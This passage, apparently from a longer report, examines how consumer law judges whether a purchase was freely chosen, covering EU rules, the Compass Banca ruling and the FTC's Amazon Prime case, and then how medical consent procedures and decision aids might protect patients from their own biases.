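Courts and regulators cannot wait for economists to agree on how to find out what people prefer. When a customer complains that a seller tricked or hurried her, a judge has to decide whether the seller broke the law, usually without knowing what she would otherwise have done. Consumer law therefore contains practical tests of whether a choice was free. Some concern the seller's methods and others the likely effect on a typical customer, but very few concern the person who actually bought.

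### The average consumer

The European Union's main test is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers almost everything businesses do to sell to consumers. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, meaning the care and good faith that people can reasonably expect of a trader, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. To materially distort someone's behaviour is to appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.

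This condition resembles the test of whether a false belief is decisive, but it concerns an imaginary person, the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. She is not a statistical average, so judges can decide how she would typically react without commissioning a survey. The practice only has to be likely to change her decision, so a regulator can act before anyone has bought anything. Britain has kept an equivalent test since leaving the EU, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) explains.

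If a seller targets a particular group, judges apply the test to its average member. They do the same if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of people who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the seller could reasonably have foreseen this. A company that sells a worthless memory tonic to people in their eighties cannot defend itself by arguing that most forty-year-olds would see through the claims.

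The directive also lists more than thirty practices that are always unfair. One is rushing customers by falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time. Dana's restarting countdown clock falls under this ban, so a regulator would not have to show that it swayed her or anyone else. That helps regulators, since messages urging people to act now had no effect in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment.

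For practices that are not on the list, the outcome depends largely on how a court interprets "average". In the same study, most people who saw the mild dark pattern still did not accept the data plan. A judge who considered only the typical participant's reaction could conclude that the design did not distort behaviour, although it produced more than half of the acceptances. The directive does not specify what share of customers a practice must influence.

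### Insurance sold with a loan

Between January 2015 and July 2018, the Italian bank Compass Banca offered insurance to customers taking out personal loans. The policies covered risks not necessarily connected to the loan, and customers could borrow without buying insurance. Italy's competition authority thought borrowers saw the loan and the insurance as a single package. In 2019 it ruled that the practice was aggressive, banned it and fined the bank €4.7 million.

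The authority would have accepted the sales if the bank had left seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, partly because its competitors would not have had to do the same. Instead, it offered to contact customers seven days after they signed the insurance contract, ask whether they wanted to keep the policy, and pay the premium for that week.

Both plans gave borrowers a week to think, but they set different defaults. Under the authority's plan, a borrower who did nothing would have had no insurance. Under the bank's plan, she would already have signed for it, and the bank would have asked whether she wanted to give it up. Status quo bias would probably have kept many borrowers insured, as it may have kept Halpern's patients from revising the directives they had signed.

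The bank appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the directive. The Council of State wanted to know whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as well as research on bounded rationality, which might justify stronger protection.

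In *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), the CJEU kept the existing definition of the average consumer but held that it leaves room for cognitive biases. A "reasonably well-informed" consumer knows what anyone can be presumed to know, but the seller has to supply the details of a particular deal. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer can still be subject to a bias. The risk of a bias alone does not make a practice unfair. An authority has to establish that, in the specific situation, the practice is apt to affect such a consumer's consent so strongly that her behaviour changes materially.

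Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a cautious update and consider the threshold rather high. They expect courts in different countries to apply it differently because the judges gave little guidance on how to establish that a bias has had this effect.

The bank could test this with an experiment, offering the loan and insurance together to some borrowers, chosen at random, and a week apart to the rest. Suppose 60 in 100 bought insurance in the first group and 25 in the second. The difference would show that the timing had a large effect, but not that a bias caused all 35 extra purchases. Some borrowers in the second group may have wanted the insurance but never got round to going back to sign. A compulsory pause protects people who buy in haste, but it can leave people who procrastinate without insurance they want.

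#### Framing and time to reflect

The CJEU used the word "framing" to describe how the bank sold the products, although the commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the term usually refers to a type of bias. The judges held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is neither on the list of practices that are always unfair nor aggressive in itself. An aggressive practice involves harassment, coercion or undue influence, and undue influence means using a position of power to put pressure on the consumer. Presenting two offers at once, with no time to reflect between the signatures, does not in itself amount to pressure, even if it is likely to create a framing bias.

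The practice could still be misleading. A seller can break the rules with accurate statements if the overall presentation makes the average consumer think she needs something she does not. The CJEU noted that a seller who presents two separate offers together may have to give extra information to prevent that impression. Compass Banca said it had told borrowers that the insurance was not tied to the loan. The CJEU left the Italian court to decide whether the practice was unfair.

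This reasoning treats the bias as a source of false beliefs, which information can correct. That approach suits borrowers who thought the insurance was compulsory, but it does less for a borrower who knows it is optional and signs because the form is in front of her and she is anxious to get the money. Because she has no false belief about the insurance and nobody has pressed her, an authority trying to protect her would have to rely on the general test of professional diligence and prove that the bank's method would have influenced a reasonably careful person too.

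The judges held that an authority cannot make lenders in general observe a cooling-off period unless national law provides for one, so a contract signed on the spot can be valid. If the authority finds a particular seller's practice unfair, it may order that seller to give customers reasonable time to reflect, but only if no equally effective measure would interfere less with the business.

### Rules about design

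Other laws apply more directly to the way a seller designs a choice. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". Under the article, the European Commission may issue guidance on practices including making one option more prominent, repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

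The ban is broadly worded, but it applies only to platforms and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. Dana's headphone shop sells its own goods on its own website, so the article does not apply to it.

California's privacy law, as amended by voters in 2020, defines a dark pattern as an interface designed or manipulated "with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent to the use of personal data. Hinrichs and De Hert quote similar language about impairing users' autonomy from recent EU rules for digital markets.

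The Californian law does not define autonomy, but the regulations under it are fairly concrete. For instance, they require businesses to make refusing as easy as accepting. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails because it offers no way to refuse. Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark pattern, which also lacked a plain refusal button, would presumably fail for the same reason. An official can check compliance by comparing buttons and counting clicks, without deciding what autonomy is. The designer's intention is not decisive under the regulations, whereas Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if it is intentional.

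#### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would apply directly in all 27 member states, whereas each state had to write the directive into its national law. It would keep the directive's general test and list of banned practices, and add rules on matters such as dark patterns and addictive design. As of early December 2026, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had yet to take positions on the proposal. The act would start to apply 12 months after it entered into force.

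According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the draft act would ban traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. This would close the gap that the Digital Services Act leaves for ordinary online shops. The Commission could add new designs to a list of dark patterns that are always illegal, and could itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

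The draft also changes who counts as vulnerable. Besides disability, age and credulity, it refers to any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A borrower in urgent need of cash might qualify, and the Italian authority had stressed that people asking for loans are usually in need. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. They also point out that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a decision, which matters for subscriptions because a seller can influence a customer who does nothing.

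Before the proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, the European consumer organisation BEUC called for a new definition of the average consumer in its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) told the Commission in its consultation response that existing laws deal with manipulative design and that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that the proposal still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. She also reports the Commission's estimate that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

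### Amazon Prime and the cancellation rule

American federal law relies more on procedure. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, anyone selling an automatically renewing subscription online must disclose its terms before taking payment details, obtain the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership scheme. It alleged that Amazon had used dark patterns to enrol millions of people who did not mean to join, and that people could join in one or two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to leave. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War.

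Amazon settled in September 2025, on the second day of a trial the court had expected to last 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion to customers. The court order requires it to offer a clear button for declining Prime and to make cancelling similar to joining (Willkie, 2025). Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025). Judge John Chun had already ruled that Amazon broke the 2010 act by taking payment details before disclosing Prime's terms, but because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the design had tricked people into joining.

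Amazon's refunds were for people who had joined Prime unintentionally or been deterred from cancelling, according to FOX 13 News' *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges* (2025). Nobody could ask millions of members what they had meant to do, so eligibility depended partly on how much they used Prime afterwards. People who had joined through certain pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in a year automatically received up to $51. Others who had used fewer than ten could claim a refund, but had to state that they had joined by mistake or had tried and failed to cancel.

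Low use is reasonable evidence that someone did not want a membership, but it is far from proof. The gym members DellaVigna and Malmendier studied joined on purpose and hardly went, and a customer who joined by accident might have used the free delivery every month because she had it.

The FTC also tried to set a general standard with its "click to cancel" rule of October 2024, which would have required sellers of nearly all automatically renewing contracts to make cancelling as easy as signing up. In July 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck it down because the agency had skipped a preliminary cost-benefit analysis. The law requires that analysis for rules with an effect on the economy of $100 million a year or more. The judges did not decide whether sellers should have to offer easy cancellation, and the 2010 act still applies. In late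 2025 the agency invited comments on a petition to restart the rulemaking.

Easy cancellation helps people who have decided to leave but not those who have forgotten that they are paying, and Einav and colleagues think forgetting is probably the more common problem. The FTC's draft rule would have required sellers to remind customers every year that their subscriptions were still running, but the agency dropped that requirement from the final rule.

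### Biased choices that pass and free ones that don't

Each of these standards can miss a choice that a bias distorted. Each can also apply to a choice that was the buyer's own.

| Standard | What officials examine | A biased choice it can miss | A free choice it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of practices that are always unfair (EU) | The seller's method | A genuine ten-minute deadline rushes Dana into buying | Dana had already decided to buy when she saw the false clock |
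| Average consumer (EU) | The likely effect on a typical person | An unusually trusting buyer believes a boast that few others would | A borrower wanted the insurance and would have bought it a week later |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | The platform's design and its effect on users | An online shop steers customers on its own website | A user who wanted the more prominent option clicks it |
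| Californian dark-pattern rules | The interface's effect on autonomy | Someone agrees out of habit on a perfectly balanced screen | Someone happy to share her data clicks "Yes" beside "Ask me later" |
| Amazon refunds | What the customer did after joining | An accidental member uses Prime often | A deliberate member hardly uses it |

When the law wrongly treats a free choice as unfree, the buyer is usually not harmed, because the authorities act against the seller and leave the purchase alone. Dana can keep her headphones even if a regulator fines the shop. The Californian rule is different, because the business cannot rely on the user's agreement even if she meant it. But she can agree again on a fair screen in a few seconds.

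The law cannot easily judge each buyer separately, although doing so might help it avoid the more harmful mistake of missing a biased choice. A seller has to know in advance what the law allows, and cannot know which of its customers are tired, trusting or bad at arithmetic. It is also difficult to prove afterwards what a customer would otherwise have done. EU law leaves that problem to claims for redress, in which consumers harmed by an unfair practice can seek compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract.

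All these standards also require the seller to have done something wrong. The New England gym members overpaid under contracts with clear prices, and the clubs profited from a mistake they had not necessarily caused. Under the European test, a regulator would have to argue that it is unprofessional to sell a plan that most buyers will underuse, which is hard to do when the same contract suits the members who go often.

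Some rules apply whether or not the choice was free. In the EU, people who buy most goods online can withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. Dana could send back her headphones whether the clock had rushed her or she had changed her mind. But she would have to realise in time that she didn't want them, and then get round to posting them.

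## Changing consent and counselling to protect patients' choices

Patients cannot return an operation the way customers can return headphones within 14 days, so any protection from their own biases has to come before treatment begins, most obviously in the consent procedure. Usually a doctor explains the options, checks that the patient has understood, and accepts their decision. Levy thinks this leaves patients to deal with their biases alone at a stressful time, and that a more restrictive procedure would give them more autonomy.

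### Levy's reforms

Levy argues that consent rules matter because they help people shape their lives by their own values. If biases often prevent this, a procedure that counters the biases can make patients more autonomous even though it limits how freely they choose. In Levy's view, Mill's principle that nobody may interfere with an adult for that adult's own good is plausible only if people pursue their goals well without help. He compares patients with scientists, who succeed largely because rivals look for faults in their work, a check that patients lack when they decide alone.

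He calls his proposals tentative. Hospitals would employ consent specialists, trained in the psychology of reasoning, to look for cognitive illusions. The specialists could tell a patient which illusion they suspect, say what they think she would choose without it, and warn her that she will regret her present choice. She might have to meet people who had faced the same decision and chosen differently. Cooling-off periods would follow, and they would be longer for treatments that people often regret. A patient who was likely to lose her nerve might face obstacles to withdrawing her consent. The patient would always make the final decision.

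If consent also protects other things, such as bodily integrity, a reform could make patients more autonomous and still wrong them.

### Who corrects the counsellor

A specialist could probably help some patients. People's forecasts about disability became more realistic when they thought about how they had adapted to past events, and a specialist could lead a patient through that exercise. But patients can resist unwelcome information. In a 1967 experiment that Levy describes, people listened through heavy static to a message linking smoking to cancer, and could press a button to clear the static. Smokers pressed it less often than non-smokers. When the message disputed the link, smokers pressed it more often. Levy accepts that some patients will ignore a specialist or think they are exceptions.

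A specialist will also suspect bias where there is none. Suppose 100 patients refuse a treatment, 20 of them because of a bias they would want to correct. The specialist spots 15 of the 20 and wrongly suspects 16 of the other 80, so more than half of the 31 patients she challenges have made no such mistake. If her persuasion works equally well on everyone, she will talk more people out of a sound choice than out of a mistaken one. She should therefore begin by asking questions, which does little harm if her suspicion is wrong, and disagree openly only if the patient's answers conflict with the choice.

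Physicians have biases too. In *Empowerment Failure*, Ubel, Scherr and Fagerlin drew partly on their observations of physicians who were trying hard to share decisions with patients. Some overlooked emotions that made it hard for patients to choose, and some recommended a treatment before discussing what the patient wanted. In *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of physicians. Every study found that a bias or personality trait affected physicians' decisions, though researchers may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Clinicians' biases have received less attention than patients'. Only 34 per cent of the studies in *Cognitive biases and heuristics in medical decision making* examined medical staff, and most used imaginary cases.

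Levy's own reasoning about science implies that a specialist working alone is as unchecked as a patient deciding alone. Hospitals could have a second specialist review some conversations, and could keep specialists independent of the surgeons whose operations they discuss. Specialists could also write down the patient's goals before hearing her choice, and question patients who accept an operation as often as those who refuse. Some methods that doctors use for diagnosis might also help. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends a planned delay before a final judgement to reduce anchoring, and a deliberate search for contrary evidence to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Specialists would still be biased, which is a good reason for Levy to leave the decision with the patient.

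### Meeting people who chose differently

Former patients know what life after a treatment is like, so hearing from them can correct a patient's mistaken forecast. Amanda Dillard and colleagues reported in 2010 that stories designed to correct mistaken forecasts made people see fewer barriers to bowel cancer screening.

But Ruth refused her blood thinner because of one vivid case, and a meeting would give her more vivid cases. Suppose she met one person who had a stroke after refusing the drug and one who had a serious bleed while taking it. She might conclude that the two dangers are equally likely, although the drug prevents three strokes for every bleed it causes. Most people who take the drug, and most who refuse it, have neither a stroke nor a serious bleed in a given year, so they would have little to tell her.

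A heart patient at a meeting could talk to people who are glad they accepted the pump, but not to those who declined it and died within the year. Meetings are therefore better for learning what a condition is like than for judging how likely an outcome is, so a specialist should also give patients the figures.

### Waiting before treatment

A waiting period helps if the cause of the mistake fades. Ruth's neighbour had the bleed last month, and in three months it may no longer dominate Ruth's thoughts. Waiting does much less for a patient whose form came with the comfort option already marked, because by the end of the wait she may have come to prefer that option.

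Delay can also harm patients. If 1,200 patients like Ruth agreed to the drug and then had to wait a month, the wait would lead to about three more strokes and about one fewer serious bleed. A cooling-off period makes more sense for an operation that is irreversible and not urgent. A patient who refuses treatment needs a second conversation, since a compulsory wait would only leave her untreated for longer.

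Since the late 1970s, Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, has usually paid for sterilisation only if at least 30 days have passed since the patient signed the consent form. The rule followed scandals in which doctors had sterilised poor women without proper consent. It gives women time to resist pressure, but it also prevents some from having an operation they want straight after giving birth. Women with private insurance don't face the same wait.

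### Obstacles to withdrawing consent

Levy's most controversial proposal concerns patients whose resolve weakens as treatment approaches. He describes a woman who carries a BRCA1 gene variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. She agrees to have both breasts removed, but withdraws because the burden of the operation is now close. Levy suggests that hospitals could require such a patient to take a long series of steps to withdraw, perhaps including several counselling sessions, especially if she had agreed to this beforehand. A milder measure would be to avoid drawing attention to the option of withdrawing.

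Suppose the operation carries a burden of 30 on the day and brings a benefit of 40 later, and the woman has a β of 0.6, so she gives anything after today 60 per cent of its full weight. When she agrees in advance, the operation is worth 0.6 × (40 − 30) = +6 to her. On the day, it is worth −30 + 0.6 × 40 = −6, so she wants to withdraw. If withdrawing carries a burden of 10, she will go ahead as she had planned, because −6 is better than −10.

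The same obstacle can keep someone with no present bias from withdrawing. Another woman learns shortly before the operation that her recovery will be much harder than she thought, which raises the burden to 45. The operation is now worth −45 + 40 = −5 to her, so withdrawing is the right decision by her own values. But the obstacle makes withdrawing worth −10, so she has the operation.

In both cases, a surgeon would be operating on someone who does not want the operation and submits because refusing is too much trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention is impermissible once a capable adult has changed her mind, even if she had consented to it repeatedly. Levy agrees that she must be able to withdraw, but his proposal does not specify what happens while she completes the steps for doing so. If the operation goes ahead in the meantime, requiring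 those steps is incompatible with consent.

The hospital could instead postpone the operation as soon as she asks, and treat the cancellation as final only after she has talked with a specialist. That respects her refusal, but it is a much weaker obstacle to cancelling, because a frightened patient can stay at home. The specialist could still ask whether she has learned something new or is only afraid now that the day is near.

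Agreeing to the obstacle in advance helps less than it may seem. Dutch law lets people with recurring mental illness sign a self-binding directive, which asks doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. The main justification is that the illness will impair their judgement during the crisis. That doesn't apply to the woman with the gene variant, who has decision-making capacity on both days and whose later judgement may be better informed.

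Keeping quiet about patients' right to withdraw is worse than openly making withdrawal difficult, because patients cannot use a right they don't know about or have forgotten. Subscription companies rely on much the same inattention. Doctors have better motives than these companies, but patients cannot check those motives.

### What decision aids achieve

A patient decision aid, such as a booklet or website, explains a choice, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The table compares people who used an aid with people who received usual care.

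| Outcome | Effect of the aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as common | 25 |
| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 1.75 times as common | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as common | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 |

If 40 in 100 people would make an informed choice that matched their values without a decision aid, about 70 would do so with one. The evidence for this result is of moderate certainty, and for the other four it is of high certainty. Consultations did not take longer when patients used an aid beforehand, and took about a minute and a half longer when they used it with the clinician.

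These are good results for something so cheap, and they are relevant to Ruth's problem. She can repeat the numbers but has the wrong impression of the risks, and aids improve both knowledge and perception of risk. An aid might show her a picture of 100 people, with the three whom the drug saves from a stroke in one colour and the one who bleeds because of it in another. It might also include a question about which outcome she fears more.

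The result on matching values deserves more caution, because the usual measures can misclassify people like Ruth. The benefit also may not extend to every decision. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids*, a review of aids for women considering breast reconstruction, found that the aids may improve knowledge but had no effect on informed choice, though the certainty of that evidence was very low. According to *Clarifying Values*, designers have limited guidance on how to align decisions with patients' values.

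Vos, Schermer and Bolt, in *Recent insights into decision-making and their implications for informed consent* (2018), think decision aids can support autonomous decisions, but that current ones need improvement because people decide much less rationally than consent theory assumes. They argue that a conception of autonomy should determine which improvements to make. This is sensible, because a designer who only wanted to remove bias might steer everyone to the "right" answer. An aid for lung cancer should show both survival and death figures, and say how many more patients die in each period, because these changes prevent misunderstandings. Martin's choice depends on how much he thinks a month of illness is worth compared with a comfortable one. An aid could show him the value at which his choice would change, but it should leave him to settle on his own figure.

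### Debiasing and better rules of thumb

Debiasing means reducing a person's biases directly, for instance by asking them to think of reasons why they might be wrong. Levy expected little from it, because people have many biases to correct and patients under stress have little attention to spare. A later review of 87 studies, *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018), is more encouraging. Sixty of the interventions were at least partly successful. Most of these were thinking strategies or tools such as visual aids. But "partly successful" is a weak standard, the quality of the studies varied widely, and the review identifies transfer to real life as a main challenge.

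Two experiments suggest that the gains from debiasing may be limited. In *An indirect debiasing method*, prompting people to think about likelihood before they judged it made them less likely to ignore how common something is. The prompt had no such effect on people whose mental resources were limited, as a frightened patient's may be. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) taught people to recognise ten biases by comparing examples, and tested them again four weeks later. The training improved performance only on tasks that involved statistical principles.

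Trying harder does not help people who don't know a better method, a point that *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* makes about asking people to justify their choices. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff use the word "boosts" for interventions that give people a better method, such as a simple rule or a clearer way to represent a risk. Unlike a nudge, which changes the choice a person faces, a boost gives her a skill that she can use elsewhere or ignore.

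The best-studied boost replaces percentages with counts of people. Suppose 1 per cent of women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, and the test detects 90 per cent of cancers but wrongly gives a positive result to 9 per cent of women without cancer. Many people conclude that a woman with a positive result probably has cancer. Expressed as counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the other 990. So only 9 of the 98 women with positive results, or about one in eleven, have cancer. A meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) found that using counts raised the share of people who solved such problems from about 4 per cent to 24 per cent, a large improvement that still left most people with the wrong answer.

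A rule of thumb can also work better than full instruction. Alejandro Drexler, Greg Fischer and Antoinette Schoar (2014) ran a trial with owners of very small businesses in the Dominican Republic. Some received standard accounting lessons, while others learned simple rules, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers. The simple rules improved how people managed their finances, but the accounting lessons had no significant effect. Patients might similarly learn to ask "Out of how many people?" whenever a story about a treatment alarms them. Ruth could ask this about her neighbour's story, but she would have to remember to do so while she was frightened.

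### Whether a biased choice must stand

Suppose Ruth has used the decision aid and a specialist has told her that she seems to be judging the drug by one bad case. She agrees that she probably is, repeats that she dreads a stroke more than a bleed, and still refuses the drug. Levy's patient with gangrene is a harder case. He will probably die without an amputation, and he refuses it only because he is sure he would be miserable afterwards, although he accepts that most people in his position adapt.

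Under the English rule stated by Lord Donaldson, both may refuse, because a competent patient needs no rational reason. *Autonomy and the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment* (Sheather, 2012) describes two hospital patients in neighbouring beds. One will die because of how he interprets a few biblical verses about blood, while the other, who does not share his faith, might recover fully. The right to refuse is not absolute, however. In the 1992 case in which Donaldson stated it, the judges allowed doctors to give a woman blood she had refused, because her condition and pressure from her mother had undermined her refusal. Pugh also sees a tension between the rule and the requirement that patients be able to weigh information. But Ruth meets that requirement, so the law protects her refusal.

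Tom Walker (not the Walker who criticised the standard test of autonomy) gives a reason for respecting such refusals in *Value of choice* that doesn't depend on autonomy. He draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued that denying someone a choice that others may make marks that person as less competent or less important. On this view, having the opportunity to choose is what matters. A patient may hand the decision to his daughter without understanding the risks, and the doctor wrongs nobody by following her decision. But a doctor who honours only the answers that patients reach in the approved way has not really offered them a choice. If younger people may refuse treatment on a whim, a hospital should not require an older patient to prove that she has reasoned well. Doctors therefore have to respect some choices that are not autonomous.

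The argument applies better to patients who refuse treatment than to those who request it, because declining to provide a useless treatment doesn't demean a patient if nobody else in the same position would get it. The argument also counts against some versions of Levy's counselling. A hospital that sent only patients with a mental illness to a consent specialist would be telling them that it trusted them less than others. It could avoid this by sending everyone who faces the same decision.

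In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) denies that autonomy is valuable enough to justify leaving people to suffer for their mistakes. She begins with a person about to drink antifreeze, believing it is a sports drink. Anyone would grab his arm, even if he refused to believe the warning. She thinks governments should prevent other grave errors in the same way, for example by banning cigarettes, if the measure meets four conditions. It must prevent something that really conflicts with people's own long-term goals, it must work, its benefits must exceed its costs (including psychological ones), and it must be the most efficient method available. She argues that New York's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants met all four. The ban cut the share of restaurants using them from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent, and few people missed the taste.

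Tom Walker's argument barely applies to the laws Conly defends, because they cover everyone and so do not single anyone out as less competent. Conly is wary of a proposal to stop poor people from buying soft drinks with food stamps, because it might convey a message about the buyers rather than about the drinks. But nobody could decide by a general law which patients should have an amputation. Someone would have to judge each patient, and any patient whom doctors overruled would be singled out.

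Conly's conditions would probably protect Ruth too. Treating her would mean forcing her to take tablets every day for years, to prevent 3 strokes a year in 100 patients like her. The patient with gangrene is different, because a single operation would probably save his life and he might later be glad of it. A review of Conly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that medicine gives competent patients an absolute right to decide, even though overriding them would sometimes advance their autonomy. The reviewer doubts that a theory based only on consequences can explain that right.

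Conly could reply that a rule allowing doctors to override patients would have bad consequences overall. Doctors would sometimes mistake an unusual value for a bias, and frightened people might stay away from hospitals. Conly also exempts choices such as marriage, because people value making them for themselves, and many feel the same about decisions to amputate a limb. These are good reasons for a firm rule against forced treatment, but they depend on how often doctors make mistakes and how patients react. On her view, unlike Donaldson's and Tom Walker's, the right to refuse treatment could therefore weaken if doctors became much better at detecting biases.

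Levy also thinks that doctors should respect a patient's decision if he persists after counselling, even if they have strong grounds for blaming it on distorted reasoning. On this view they may not override him, but they can still try to help. The patient with gangrene might agree to talk to someone who has lost a leg, or to let the surgeon ask him again the next morning while there is still time to operate. Ruth's doctor has more time and can ask her about strokes and bleeds at each check-up.
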